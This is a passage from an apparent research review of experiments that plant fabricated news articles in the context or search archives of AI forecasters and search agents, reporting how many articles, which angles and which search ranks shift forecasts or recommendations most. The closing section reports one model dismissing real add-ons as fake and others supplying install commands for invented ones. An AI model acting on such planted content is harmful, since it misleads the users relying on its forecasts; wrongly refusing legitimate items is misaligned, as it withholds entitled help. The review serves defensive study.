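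Other experiments have also found that models can spot a problem and still fail to act on it. Pradhan and Goley (2026), in *Trust, but Don't Verify*, gave six models a workplace message thread in which four sources disagreed about a number. In one version, a source reported customer retention from a sample of 2,400 with a 95% confidence interval only 0.06 percentage points wide, when it should have been three or four points wide. Asked to review that claim alone, Claude Opus 4.5 identified the error every time. Yet when the models had to combine all four sources into one estimate, adding impossible statistics to a source raised its influence about 74% as much as adding valid ones did.

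Pradhan and Goley also tried a checklist that named the exact errors to look for. They conclude that it made models more sceptical in general, because most models that gave less weight to impossible figures also gave less weight to valid ones. Their results for Opus 4.5 are somewhat more encouraging. On a scale where 0 means the model follows the other sources and 1 means it follows the source in question, the checklist lowered the weight on impossible figures from 0.67 to 0.28 and on valid figures from 0.68 to 0.50. But an invented fine, unlike an impossible interval, need not contain an error that a reader can find with arithmetic.

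The publisher's name may not help much either. In *Information Discernment in Large Language Models*, Ashkinaze, Kurek and colleagues (2026) asked 13 models for a number, told them that a named news site gave a different one, and asked again. The models were barely more likely to make the larger revision for the more reliable site. They gave a site's popularity about twice as much weight as its reliability, but neither had much influence. The questions concerned established facts and the newest model was GPT-5, so the result may not carry over to current forecasters. It does suggest why an article from a fictional wire service can be persuasive.

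### Two fabrications that disagree

An attacker might want to make a forecast unusable instead of moving it in a particular direction. Zhang and Stadie tried this on 41 stock questions by planting two articles that argued opposite ways. They expected the conflict to make the forecaster cautious and lead to more "no call" decisions.

| Articles in the basic forecaster's context | Forecasts on the attacker's side | No call |
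|---|---|---|
| Nothing planted | not applicable | 68% |
| Planted article alone | 86% | 30% |
| Counter-article alone | 9% | 26% |
| Both, planted article first | 44% | 31% |
| Both, counter-article first | 35% | 26% |
| Planted article and a genuine one | 87% | 28% |

With two conflicting articles, the model made "no call" about as often as with one, and less than half as often as with clean inputs. The median forecast was nearly twice as large as the clean one, and only the direction became unpredictable. On a question about Texas Instruments, one article reported an $18.5 billion supply deal with Apple and the other reported an antitrust lawsuit from the US Department of Justice. The clean forecast was a rise of 0.6% over five days. The forecast became a rise of 4.0% when the deal was listed first and a fall of 6.5% when the lawsuit was first.

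The order of the articles had such a large effect only in some cases. On average, putting an article first shifted the forecast by about nine points, and the content of the articles mattered more. Adding a second copy of each article changed little.

When the forecasters saw both articles, 83% of their rationales mentioned the disagreement, but none of the 614 that Zhang and Stadie examined hedged on the direction. *Detecting Is Not Resolving* (2026) reports the same pattern in models that answer questions from retrieved documents. Prompting those models to be careful made them more aware of contradictions, but the effect on the safety of their answers varied by model and was often harmful.

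In the AIA copy, different agents picked different sides, which cancelled out some of the conflict. Its forecasts followed the attacker 53% of the time with both articles, down from 79% with one. It made no call in 61% of cases, compared with 76% when nothing was planted.

A second fabricated article arguing the other side gives an honest user little protection. Among forecasts that had originally opposed the attacker, it cut the reversal rate from 80% to 41%, but only 17% reversed when the forecasts were rerun without a fabricated article. Once one fabricated article was at the top of the short reading list given to the model, adding more on the same side did not help the attacker. On 83 questions where the clean forecast was confident and opposed the attacker, one article reversed 76% of forecasts, and so did three.

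The results may not apply to other forecasters because the test required a single percentage return every time. A model could show caution only by predicting a smaller move, not by reporting a wider range of outcomes. Conflicting articles might have a different effect on yes/no questions, where a forecaster can express uncertainty by moving towards 0.5.

### Whether the written reasoning mentions the article

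Users have some chance of catching a false article if forecasters openly cite the articles that influence their forecasts. Sarfati and colleagues examined whether an 8-billion-parameter model that Eternis had trained for forecasting does this. They added one misleading article to the material for each of 489 questions and compared the model's full reasoning with its forecasts.

The model adopted the misleading evidence and cited it on 81% of the questions. It mentioned the article but resisted it on 15%, and adopted the evidence without mentioning the article on only 2.5%, or 12 questions. These figures include questions on which the original forecast already agreed with the article, so they don't measure how often the article reversed a forecast. A tester can usually tell from the written reasoning whether the model used a planted article. A user can see the citation too, but still has to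 know that the source is false.

The reasoning was a poorer guide to what influenced the forecast when Sarfati and colleagues removed genuine articles one at a time. Removing an article changed the forecast by more than five percentage points in 460 cases, and in 107 of these (23%) the reasoning showed no change beyond normal variation. The two rates have different denominators and cannot be compared directly. But an article can evidently influence a forecast without noticeably changing the reasoning, so a test that counts citations may miss part of an attack's effect.

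Sarfati and colleagues also trained a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's internal activity and estimates whether its forecast is correct. They compared the probe's estimate before and after each article was added or removed. The estimate moved in the same direction as the stated forecast in 84% of 1,792 cases, and in 79% of the 107 cases where the model's reasoning did not mention the article. This could help a tester who has access to the model's internals and can run it with and without the article, but a user who has only one forecast has no article-free run to compare it with.

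More reasoning might not make the forecaster harder to mislead. On 67% of test questions, a larger model from the same family gave the same answer without reasoning as it usually gave with reasoning. When the immediate answer was wrong, reasoning corrected it only 4% of the time. This evidence is indirect because the questions contained no planted articles, but it suggests that much of a forecast is determined when the model reads its sources.

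### Genuine coverage with a slant

Accurate news can also push a forecast the wrong way. In *Belief Propagation in LLM World Models*, Khandoga, Kostiuk and colleagues (2026) studied 111 Polymarket questions about the war in Ukraine, 65 of them about whether one side would take or hold a particular place. They asked language models to predict the market price up to seven days ahead, first with little more than current price data and then with English-language news, a price chart, a war map and traders' comments.

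With price data alone, the three main models overestimated the chance of Russian territorial gains by an average of 2.0 percentage points relative to the later market price. Adding the English-language material raised the average overestimate to 3.4 points. The increase was 2.4 points for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 1.4 for GPT-5-mini and a statistically insignificant 0.5 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Because the models received the news together with the map, chart and comments, these figures do not isolate the effect of the articles. The added material did not worsen forecasts in this way on questions about diplomacy, which suggests that the problem comes from how the sources cover the fighting.

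When the English-language material pushed a forecast towards Russian capture, the push was wrong 64% to 72% of the time. Khandoga and colleagues compare this with 50%, but that benchmark is probably too low. Only three of the 65 territorial questions resolved YES, and prices in such markets tend to fall often by small amounts and rise rarely by large ones, so even random upward pushes would be wrong more than half the time. Stronger evidence comes from a fourth model, whose training data included the outcomes but whose upward pushes were still wrong 72% of the time, about as often as those of the models trained without them.

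The clean forecast therefore already reflects the slant of whatever the system reads, so it is not a neutral baseline for measuring manipulation. An attacker could add to that slant by promoting true stories that favour one side, and checking each article for false claims would not catch this. Adding Ukrainian military sources reduced the overestimate by only 0.1 to 0.3 points, depending on the model. The English-language material added only 1.4 points on average, while five invented articles moved Lu and Zhang's forecasts by about 16, although the models and questions were different.

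## Experiments that plant articles in a searchable archive

In an own-retrieval test, the tester adds the planted article to an archive of genuine news and lets the forecaster search as it normally would. The attack can then fail because the search misses the article, not only because the model discounts it. Lu and Zhang ran such a test, as did Zhang and Stadie, and their results seem to conflict. With a search that compared embeddings only, Lu and Zhang's forecasters found 84% of the planted articles, while Zhang and Stadie's found the planted article in 2% of runs. Planting more articles made the attack much stronger in Lu and Zhang's archive but hardly any stronger in Zhang and Stadie's.

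### 500 questions and 17.4 million articles

Lu and Zhang drew their 500 questions at random from 734 resolved yes/no questions that appeared on ForecastBench between July 2024 and August 2025. Two thirds came from Polymarket and the rest from the forecasting sites Manifold, Metaculus and INFER. The archive held 17.4 million English-language articles from about 10,600 publishers, all from the news collection of Common Crawl, a non-profit that archives the web.

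A test on past events is invalid if the search returns articles from after the forecast date. The publication dates listed in this archive were unreliable, ranging from 1995 to 2029, so Lu and Zhang used the time when the crawler fetched each page instead. They checked 10,000 search results and found none from after the cutoff.

Two of the three forecasters ran on Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with about 7 billion parameters. The third ran on Hermes 3, an 8-billion-parameter model built on Meta's Llama. The Hermes forecaster and the basic Qwen forecaster used the pipeline's basic relevance filter, which keeps up to ten articles. The strict Qwen forecaster used the stricter filter, which keeps up to five, and was prompted to give more weight to base rates.

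All three forecasters did poorly. Only 15% of the questions resolved YES, so answering 0.15 every time would have given a Brier score of 0.127. The strict Qwen forecaster scored 0.184, Hermes 0.226 and the basic Qwen forecaster 0.250, the same as always answering 0.5. Market prices scored 0.074. The basic Qwen forecaster did better without any news, at 0.159, because its forecasts rose with the number of articles it read. They averaged 0.20 when the search returned no articles and 0.46 when it returned three to five.

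Qwen2.5-7B also wrote the planted articles. Each was 350 to 500 words long, was dated 1 to 20 days before the forecast and took one of eight journalistic angles, such as a breaking report or a regional reaction. Lu and Zhang didn't tune the articles to the search system, but some of the invented claims were very strong. One article for the Tether question reported that the company had filed for bankruptcy, which comes close to stating the outcome. Other articles contained mistakes, such as a team's record for a season that had not begun. Lu and Zhang think these mistakes weakened the attack.

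### What five planted articles did

| Forecaster | Attacker's direction | Raw shift | Net shift | Reversal rate | Reversal above placebo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic Qwen | YES | 0.215 | 0.179 | 74% | 44 points |
| Basic Qwen | NO | 0.097 | 0.133 | 62% | 45 points |
| Basic Qwen | Against the clean forecast | 0.286 | 0.195 | 69% | 46 points |
| Strict Qwen | YES | 0.290 | 0.221 | 77% | 54 points |
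| Strict Qwen | NO | 0.077 | 0.147 | 65% | 41 points |
| Strict Qwen | Against the clean forecast | 0.346 | 0.233 | 73% | 50 points |
| Hermes | YES | 0.157 | 0.127 | 76% | 45 points |

These figures come from the paper's results table. The abstract gives a narrower range of reversal rates, 69–73%, for all three forecasters, but 69% and 73% are the rates for the Qwen forecasters when the attacker pushed against the clean forecast.

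Raw shifts are largest when the attacker pushes against the clean forecast. Part of this is chance, because a forecast that was unusually high in the clean run will tend to be lower in the next run whatever the forecaster reads. The placebo articles alone moved the basic Qwen forecaster 0.09 in the attacker's direction on this measure. Subtracting that leaves a net shift close to the one for a plain push towards YES.

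The reversal rates need the same correction. Five placebo articles pushed 30% of the basic Qwen forecaster's low forecasts above 0.5, so only 44 of the 74 percentage points in the top row come from what the planted articles claimed.

Hermes moved less than the Qwen forecasters, but it still moved by 0.127 in response to articles that a different model had written. An attacker therefore doesn't need to know which model will read the article. For the basic Qwen forecaster, the net shift towards YES was larger on Polymarket questions (0.193) than on Metaculus questions (0.125), which have longer horizons and more detailed rules for deciding the outcome. Zhang and Stadie also found fewer reversals at longer horizons in their forced-context tests.

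### How many articles a 20-point shift takes

Lu and Zhang varied the number of articles only for the basic Qwen forecaster, and only when pushing towards YES. One article per question raised the average forecast by 0.13 and reversed 56% of opposing forecasts. Three articles reversed 70%, and five reversed 74% and raised the average by 0.215. Ten reversed 89% and raised the average by 0.27, just over twice the increase from one article.

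The shift grows roughly with the logarithm of the number of articles *k*. A curve through the measured points at one and ten articles is

shift(*k*) ≈ 0.13 + 0.14 × log₁₀ *k*

At five articles it gives 0.23, slightly above the measured 0.215. Each doubling of the number of articles adds about 0.04.

Setting the shift to 0.20 on this curve gives *k* ≈ 3.2 articles, and interpolating between the measured points at one and five articles gives 3.8. By either estimate, an attacker would have to plant four articles to shift the forecast by 20 points.

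That estimate is for the raw shift, which includes this forecaster's tendency to raise its forecast whenever it reads more news. The net shift with five articles was only 0.179. Lu and Zhang ran the placebo only with five articles, so the net shift for any other number is a guess. If ten placebo articles raised the forecast by 0.036, as five did, the net shift would be 0.234 with ten planted articles and would pass 0.20 at about seven. If the placebo effect doubled to 0.072, the net shift with ten articles would be 0.198, just short of the 0.20 target.

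The one-article reversal rate has no placebo comparison either. About 12% of this forecaster's answers crossed 0.5 on a plain rerun, and 30% of its low forecasts crossed 0.5 with five placebo articles. If the rate for one placebo article lies between those figures, a single planted article adds 26 to 44 percentage points to the reversal rate.

Four planted articles would shift the average forecast by 20 points, but forecasts on many questions would move much less and some much more. This estimate is for a weak forecaster whose answers were often far from the market price even without planted articles. It gave Nice a 0.25 chance of winning the French football league when the market price was 0.01, and five planted articles raised that forecast to 0.85.

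### Search rank and share of the reading list

Lu and Zhang also grouped the questions in the five-article test by how well the planted articles did in the search. The average shift was 0.26 where a planted article ranked first and 0.08 where the best one ranked between 7th and 20th. The shift was also larger where the planted text was closer to the search query. It reached 0.39 where planted articles made up at least three quarters of what the model kept.

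These comparisons are weak evidence about cause because they are between different questions. A planted article ranks first most easily when a question has little genuine coverage, which also leaves the forecaster less to weigh against it. Zhang and Stadie's test with two conflicting articles better isolates the effect of position because it changed only their order. In that test, being first made a difference of about nine percentage points.

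### The publisher's name

Lu and Zhang attributed the same articles to major wire services, obscure websites, or the outlets that appeared most often in the archive. The forecast shifts were 0.215, 0.212 and 0.214, respectively. They conclude that an article's source does not affect the forecast.

A simpler explanation is that the label never reached the model. The prompts printed in the paper have a place for the article's text but none for its publisher, and the model makes its forecast from bullet points that summarise the text. The search compares only the headline and the opening of each article. If the model never received the label, the experiment can't show how the model would have responded to it.

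Other evidence suggests that it might have responded. In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) gave 13 open models, including the same Qwen2.5-7B, two conflicting tables about a fictional person, organisation or product, each attributed to an invented source. All 13 models ranked types of source consistently, typically preferring government agencies, then newspapers, then private individuals and social media accounts. But in the test on real news sites described earlier, Ashkinaze and colleagues found that reliability had very little influence. A forecaster that displays the publisher may therefore resist obscure outlets somewhat better than Lu and Zhang's result implies, though an attacker can also give a false publisher name.

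Schuster and colleagues found that repetition easily overcame these preferences. When the social media account's table appeared twice and the government agency's once, every model switched to the social media version. The probability of that answer rose by about 30 percentage points on average, even though both copies came from the same account. A single copy that named two accounts as its sources had an effect of only about 6 points, so the models responded much more to repeated text than to the number of sources.

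### Why the stricter forecaster moved further

The strict Qwen forecaster was more accurate than the basic one, but the attack moved it further. With five articles pushing towards YES, its net shift was 0.221, compared with 0.179 for the basic forecaster. Lu and Zhang attribute this to the strict forecaster's higher relevance threshold, which removes mostly genuine news because planted articles score very highly for relevance. On average, planted articles filled 3.7 of the strict forecaster's five article slots and 4.1 of the basic forecaster's ten.

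The basic forecaster probably kept fewer than the ten articles it was allowed. In another test, Lu and Zhang had it make a separate forecast from each article it kept, plus one with no article, and counted about seven forecasts. That implies about six articles, so the planted share probably rose from about two thirds to three quarters, a much smaller increase than the limits of ten and five suggest.

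The two forecasters also had different prompts. The strict forecaster's prompt told the model to stay near the base rate unless reports described concrete, confirmed developments, and an invented article full of named officials and exact figures fits that description well. Its clean forecasts were also lower, averaging 0.39 against 0.49, which left more room for a push upwards. As a share of the distance to certainty, the two forecasters moved about equally far towards YES (36% for the strict one and 35% for the other), but the strict one moved further towards NO (38% against 27%).

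The experiment therefore shows that a more accurate forecaster can be easier to manipulate, but it doesn't establish that the filter is the reason. To test that, a tester would have to change the relevance threshold while keeping the prompt and the length of the reading list fixed.

### How often a single search finds the article

Zhang and Stadie added one fabricated article per question to archives of financial news and ran the five single-search designs from their forced-context tests. Each archive covered the two weeks before the forecast date and contained about 3,000 passages of 220 words.

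| Design | How it chooses what the model reads | Exposure |
|---|---|---|
| Dense | Takes the five passages with the nearest embeddings | 2% |
| Iterative | Alternates search and reasoning up to three times | 3% |
| Corrective | Takes the five nearest, then drops any that the model grades as incorrect | 3% |
| Multi-query | Merges the results of three queries that the model writes | 4% |
| Hybrid | Combines keyword and embedding search, then reranks the results | 15% |

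The hybrid design takes the 50 best passages by keyword match and the 50 best by embedding, and merges the two lists. A second model then reads the query with each of the top 20 passages and picks the best five. Zhang and Stadie think both the keyword matching and the reranking favour an article about exactly the right company and event. Exposure for this design ranged from 7% to 29% across the four periods of news. The choice of forecasting model made no clear difference.

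The hybrid search found the article more often on prediction-market questions, in 23% of runs on sports, 28% on economic releases and 33% on politics. It may also find a lightly altered genuine article more easily than an invented one. Exposure was 26% for genuine stock news with one fact changed and 17% for invented articles. The samples were small, and the intervals overlap widely.

### Copies and different angles

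On 75 stock questions, Zhang and Stadie increased the number of planted articles by adding paraphrases of the original. The hybrid search found at least one planted article in 21% of runs with one planted, 28% with two, 27% with four and 28% with eight. The reversal rate was about the same with eight articles as with one.

If the eight had each turned up independently in 21% of runs, at least one would have turned up in 85% of runs. But paraphrases aren't retrieved independently, because their similar words and embeddings make them rank close together. A query that misses the original usually misses its copies too, and retrieving the copies along with the original adds little.

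Exposure was much higher when the articles covered the same invented event from different angles. On 44 questions, Zhang and Stadie compared four articles with the same angle to four that approached the event through different topics, such as the company's earnings or the wider economy. Exposure was 25% with either one article or four of the same kind, but 59% with four different ones. Four independent chances of 25% would give 68%, so the varied articles came fairly close to being independent. They shared no more words with the question than the original article did, so better keyword matching doesn't explain the gain.

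The reversal rate rose from 26% with one article to 42% with four varied ones. The test used only 44 questions, and the 95% intervals overlap (12% to 42% and 27% to 58%), but the size of the increase is plausible. The hybrid forecaster's reversal rate was 76% with a planted article and 20% without one, so a 34-point increase in exposure should raise the reversal rate by about 19 points (0.34 × 56). The observed increase was 15 points.

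### When many agents search

The copies of the AIA Forecaster and the Grok system also used the hybrid search, but their agents wrote their own queries and searched repeatedly. On the 60 stock questions that all three systems answered, a single hybrid search found the planted article in 17% of runs, while at least one agent found it in 88% of the AIA copy's runs and 90% of the Grok copy's. On ForecastBench's seven-day stock questions, the two multi-agent systems found it in 95% of runs, compared with 4% for the single-search designs.

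Zhang and Stadie see this as the same effect they found with varied articles. An attacker can publish articles from several angles in the hope that one matches the query, but ten agents with different queries already cover many angles. Searching thoroughly helps accuracy, but it also makes the agents more likely to find planted articles.

Even so, the AIA copy reversed only 33% of opposing stock forecasts. It had reversed 54% in the forced-context test, so with 88% of runs exposed, it should have reversed at least 48% (0.88 × 0.54). The main problem with this calculation, as with the Grok copy, is that a run counts as exposed if any one agent found the article, whereas the forced-context test gave it to every agent. Alur and colleagues report that in the original AIA Forecaster, agents working on the same question can follow very different search paths, so some may find an article that others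 never see.

A run can count as exposed when very few agents have read the article. Suppose that each agent has the same independent chance of finding it. An 88% chance that at least one succeeds then needs only a 19% chance per agent:

1 − (1 − 0.19)¹⁰ ≈ 0.88

That is about two agents out of ten. The real average is probably higher, because the article is easier to find on some questions than on others.

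The final forecast is normally the average of the agents' forecasts, so it depends on how many agents read the article. Suppose agents predict a rise of 1% if they haven't read it and a fall of 2% if they have. If three out of ten agents read it, the average is a rise of 0.1%, but if four do, it is a fall of 0.2%.

This explanation can be checked on the prediction-market questions, because both multi-agent systems answered all 308 of them in both tests. The table compares the measured rate with the product of exposure and the forced-context reversal rate.

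| System | Questions | Exposure | Forced-context reversal | Product | Measured reversal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIA copy | Stocks | 88% | 54% | 48% | 33% |
| AIA copy | Sports | 88% | 31% | 27% | 22% |
| AIA copy | Politics | 98% | 63% | 62% | 63% |
| AIA copy | Economic releases | 89% | 62% | 55% | 46% |
| Grok copy | Stocks | 90% | 93% | 84% | 41% |
| Grok copy | Sports | 85% | 33% | 28% | 26% |
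| Grok copy | Politics | 97% | 77% | 75% | 74% |
| Grok copy | Economic releases | 83% | 69% | 57% | 57% |

The product is almost exactly right for both systems on political questions, which suggests that when one agent found the article, most of the others did too. A political question usually concerns one event, so agents are likely to run similar searches. The large shortfalls are on stocks, where one agent may look up earnings and another competitors or interest rates. Some of the stock shortfall could have other causes. The forced-context figures cover 100 stock questions and the own-retrieval figures only 60, and an article found in a later search may influence an agent less than one at the top of its first results.

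The AIA supervisor read the planted article in 78% of stock runs. It searches after reading the agents' arguments, so if an agent cites an invented fine, the supervisor may well search for that fine to check it and find the same article, which is the claim's only source.

In practice, these systems were most vulnerable on political questions. When they had to find one planted article themselves, the AIA copy reversed 63% of opposing political forecasts and the Grok copy reversed 74%, compared with 31% for the single hybrid search. On stocks, the AIA copy and the single search both reversed 33%, but most of the single search's reversals would have happened anyway.

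### Why one archive gave 84% and the other 2%

The size of the archive can't explain the gap, because the article was much harder to find in the smaller archive. Whether a search finds the planted article depends on how many genuine texts are closer to the query. Zhang and Stadie's stock archives consisted entirely of recent financial news, with many passages about each large company. A question about Disney's return over the next five days doesn't mention a fine, so an article about an invented fine is not especially likely to rank above other Disney coverage. Lu and Zhang's questions typically named a specific event, such as Tether becoming insolvent, and their planted articles reported that event or something very similar.

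Lu and Zhang's search also returned more results, 20 articles compared with five passages in Zhang and Stadie's, so an article ranked tenth would count as found in the first study and missed in the second. Lu and Zhang's forecasters used six queries instead of one, but that probably matters less, since using multiple queries raised exposure only from 2% to 4% when the search still returned five results.

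Sung, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability Stress Testing of RAG Retrieval under Query-Relevant Corpus Poisoning*, tested how a planted document's similarity to the query affects whether a search retrieves it. They planted documents in two public collections of scientific and medical texts and recorded whether any reached the top ten results. With an embedding model from the same family as the ones in both forecasting studies, planting five documents that contained the full query put at least one in the top ten every time. A separate test on long queries used a search that combined keywords with a simpler measure of meaning. Documents with two random words from the query reached the top ten 39.5% of the time, and documents with four did so 89.5% of the time. News articles that never quote the question should rank lower than documents that repeat it, and the steep rise between two words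 and four shows how two embedding searches can produce exposure as different as 2% and 84%.

The planted articles may also have benefited from their style. Xion and Nejdl (2026), in *Training-Induced Bias Toward LLM-Generated Content in Dense Retrieval*, compared human texts with AI-written versions and found that training on MS MARCO, a widely used set of search queries and answers, made embedding searches rank the AI-written versions higher. Models without this training showed no consistent preference. *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text* (2026) traces the bias to the training examples, in which relevant passages tend to be more fluent and specific than irrelevant ones.

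Both forecasting studies used a language model to write the planted articles, so this bias alone can't explain why their results differ. But Zhang and Stadie rejected articles whose style fell outside the normal range for genuine news, while Lu and Zhang's articles were far more predictable, word by word, than real reporting. If the search favoured predictable text, Lu and Zhang's articles would have benefited more, though neither study tested this.

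### Why more articles helped in only one study

Lu and Zhang wrote their extra articles from up to eight angles, so adding articles also added variety, and variety is what raised exposure in Zhang and Stadie's tests. The two studies would probably have disagreed less if Lu and Zhang had planted paraphrases instead.

Variety can explain only part of the rise in reversals from 56% to 89%, though, because a single article was already easy to find in Lu and Zhang's archive. Suppose the model had an 84% chance of reading that article, the same as for each article in the five-article test, and that 12% of opposing forecasts would reverse without it. About 64% of opposing forecasts must then have reversed when the model read the article. If the model always read it, the overall rate would rise from 56% to 64%, and the other 25 points must come from the model reading several planted articles at once.

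Extra planted articles also push out genuine ones. In the keyword-and-meaning search that Sung and colleagues tested on scientific texts, one planted document reached the top ten on every query, so adding four more could not raise exposure. But it did reduce the share of queries with at least one relevant genuine document in the top ten from 65% to 55%. The basic Qwen forecaster had up to ten places for articles, and each additional planted article could take another.

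In Zhang and Stadie's forced-context test, by contrast, three fabricated articles reversed no more forecasts than one, perhaps partly because one article had already reversed most of the forecasts that could be reversed. Zhang and Stadie also used much stronger commercial models, whose forecasts may depend more on what the most dramatic article reports than on how many articles report it. The 7–8-billion-parameter models raised their forecasts with almost any additional article, and Schuster and colleagues found that open models of this size respond strongly to repeated text.

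The multi-agent designs fall between these two cases. Their searches nearly always find a planted article even when there is only one, so adding more can hardly increase the share of runs in which at least one agent reads one. But more articles could increase how many agents read one, which matters on stock questions, and could take up more of the 22 or so passages that each agent reads. Extra articles might therefore help an attacker more against these systems than against a single search. Zhang and Stadie varied the number of articles only with simpler designs, so the published results for the strongest forecasters cover only one planted article.

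## Experiments on search and trading agents

Other AI agents also act on what their searches return. Search agents answer factual questions or recommend products, and trading agents decide whether to buy, sell or hold. The failure rates of these agents don't translate directly into shifts in a forecast's probability. But researchers have tested more models on these tasks than on forecasting, and controlled the position of the planted pages more closely.

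### One false article at the top of the results

In *The Synthetic Web*, Shah and Ozgur (2026) generated four artificial internets with thousands of linked articles, so they knew which claims were true. Truthful articles contained exact answers to their 587 questions, and they dropped any question that a strong model could answer without searching. Six OpenAI models could search and read without limit. In the attacked runs, one false article on the question's topic appeared at the top of the first search's results.

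| Model | Accuracy, clean | Accuracy, attacked | Tool calls, clean | Tool calls, attacked | Brier score, clean | Brier score, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 65% | 18% | 6.5 | 6.6 | 0.33 | 0.59 |
| o3 | 48% | 17% | 3.9 | 4.2 | 0.29 | 0.38 |
| o1 | 39% | 8% | 1.8 | 1.9 | 0.38 | 0.52 |
| GPT-4o | 27% | 4% | 1.1 | 1.1 | 0.49 | 0.64 |

The other two models, o4-mini and o1-mini, hardly ever searched and got almost nothing right even in clean runs. Tool calls, which include searches and articles opened, barely increased when the false article contradicted the rest of the archive. People who tried a small sample of the questions scored 98% without the false article and 93% with it, so people could still find the right answers.

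The Brier scores here compare each model's stated confidence with whether its answer was correct. Shah and Ozgur also report the average gap between confidence and accuracy, which rose from 0.30 to 0.64 for GPT-5. If that gap was all overconfidence, GPT-5's average confidence was about 95% in clean runs (0.65 + 0.30) and 82% in attacked runs (0.18 + 0.64). Its confidence fell by 13 points while its accuracy fell by 47. By the same calculation, o1's confidence stayed at 73%, so a user could not have told from either model's average confidence that something had gone wrong.

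Forecasting differs from these experiments because the artificial internets contained the right answers, while no article can contain the outcome of a future event. More searching can show a forecaster that no other outlet has reported an invented fine, but it can't show how the event will turn out.

Shah and Ozgur suggest that models rely too heavily on the first result. But they tested only the first position, so their experiment can't separate the effect of rank from the effect of a persuasive false article. The newest model they tested was GPT-5.

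### What the first rank is worth

Luo and Chen (2026), in *One Polluted Page Is Enough*, tested a single altered page at different positions in the search results. Their benchmark, FORGE, gives a model ten saved web pages and typically asks it to recommend five products or places. On each altered page, an invented brand replaces the most prominent real one, while the page's address, position and remaining text stay the same. The attack succeeds if the invented brand appears anywhere in the answer, even fifth in a list, which is a lower bar than reversing a forecast.

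Luo and Chen ran the rank test on six open-weight models and 45 digital products. With the altered page at rank 1, the models recommended the invented brand between 2% and 27% of the time, with an average of 13%. At every lower rank the average was between 1% and 4%, although the two most vulnerable models reached 11% and 13% at rank 3.

*How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?* (Chen, Ren and colleagues, 2026) found no clear advantage to placing planted pages at the top of the search results. In its benchmark, SearchGEO, agents search stored Google results for 44 questions about health, finance, law and consumer technology. Some of the ten results are invented pages that promote a product or service, and the attack succeeds if the agent recommends it. When three such pages appeared to agree independently, Gemini 3 Flash recommended the target 77% of the time when they were at the top of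 the results, 64% in the middle and 77% at the bottom. With about 44 questions per position, the test could have missed a moderate advantage, but it would have detected a drop as steep as FORGE's.

Rank therefore seems to matter most when a page stands alone. It also matters when a system reads only the first few results. Both benchmarks gave the model all ten results, but a forecaster that keeps five passages never receives the sixth. In Zhang and Stadie's test, once a forecaster had two conflicting articles, their order mattered less than their content.

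In FORGE's saved results, the first position was also the most likely to hold a page from a site anyone can write on, such as a forum or blog platform. At least 52% of queries had such a page at rank 1, compared with 25% at rank 2. Most of the queries were Chinese product searches, and results for news searches may be quite different.

### Several pages that agree

Adding altered pages at the top of FORGE's results raised the average success rate across the six models from 13% with one page to 25% with two, 36% with three, 50% with five and 78% with ten. Based on the single-page rates at ranks 1, 2 and 3, three independent pages would have succeeded about 18% of the time. The measured rate was twice that, so the pages reinforced one another. Each altered page also removed a real brand from view, which a publisher could do only by outranking genuine pages.

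In SearchGEO, the number of different sources mattered more than the number of pages. Gemini 3 Flash recommended the target 39% of the time with one page, 55% with two and 77% with three when each page looked like a different kind of source, such as a review, a forum thread or a news article. Repeating one institutional source two or three times made little difference. Zhang and Stadie's paraphrases added little because a search that missed one usually missed them all, whereas Chen and colleagues put every page directly into the results.

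Extra pages probably add less when the forecaster already follows the first one, as it did in Zhang and Stadie's forced-context test. A single altered page in FORGE left far more room for extra pages to increase the effect. An invented brand name in a product review is also much weaker evidence than a report that a company has just received a large fine.

### Models that pass one test and fail another

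FORGE's 12 models recommended the invented brand between 13% and 74% of the time when three altered pages were at the top of the search results. The rates for SearchGEO's 13 models, four of which FORGE also tested, ranged from 0% to 31.4%. SearchGEO's rates are averages over six kinds of attack. Three of these, which hid text in a page or changed only its search summary, almost never worked.

| Model | SearchGEO, all attacks | SearchGEO, three agreeing sources | FORGE, three altered pages |
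|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 0% | 50% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 9% | 9% | 52% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 21% | 52% | 40% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 31% | 73% | 13% |

Gemini 3 Flash was the most vulnerable model in SearchGEO and the least vulnerable in FORGE. Language explains some of this difference. FORGE's main test is in Chinese, and Luo and Chen repeated three of its categories in English with 30 trials per model. In English, Gemini 3 Flash's rate rose from 22% to about 60%, and Claude Sonnet 4.6's fell from 67% to about 47%. The two models are then in the same order as in SearchGEO, but Claude's rate is still far from 0%.

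The style of the planted text probably explains much of the rest. On a subset of 75 products, Claude Sonnet 4.6 recommended the invented brand 47% of the time when Luo and Chen changed only the name. The rate was 7% when they inserted a promotional paragraph and 24% when they replaced the whole page with a promotional review. The other 11 models all recommended the invented brand most often with the full review. Claude seems to detect promotional writing, which SearchGEO's pages contain, but to miss a changed name in a genuine page. The nearest equivalent in forecasting is a real news report with one figure altered.

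Larger models weren't reliably safer in FORGE. Luo and Chen tested two models with reasoning on and off, and turning it on raised the attack success rate by 18 percentage points in one and 9 in the other. The software around the model also matters, as it does in forecasting systems. Chen and colleagues ran three models inside OpenClaw, an open-source program for running AI assistants. Overall attack success fell for two of them and rose slightly for Gemini 3 Flash. Against Gemini, the success rate of pages with forged institutional authority rose from 27% to 59%.

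### Why the most resistant models fail in opposite ways

In SearchGEO, attacks succeeded least often against Claude Sonnet 4.6 (0%) and GPT-5.4-mini (0.8%). Claude often flagged the planted pages as looking coordinated and based its answers on the other pages. GPT-5.4-mini averaged 1.4 searches per question, compared with Claude's 2.3, and Chen and colleagues think it relied mainly on knowledge from its training. DeepSeek V4 Pro searched most, at 4.9 times per question, but 9% of attacks on it still succeeded, so more searching doesn't explain the other models' resistance.

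Chen and colleagues asked Claude and GPT-5.4-mini to recommend add-ons for OpenClaw in ten high-stakes situations. Without planted content, GPT-5.4-mini gave a reasonable answer every time. Claude never gave a useful one, and in eight cases it dismissed OpenClaw or its add-ons as fake or unsafe, although they are real. When three planted pages promoted an invented add-on, Claude refused all ten times, while GPT-5.4-mini gave the installation command each time. Across OpenClaw and two similar products, Claude accepted none of 18 invented add-ons, GPT-5.4-mini accepted 17, and the larger GPT-5.5 accepted 16.

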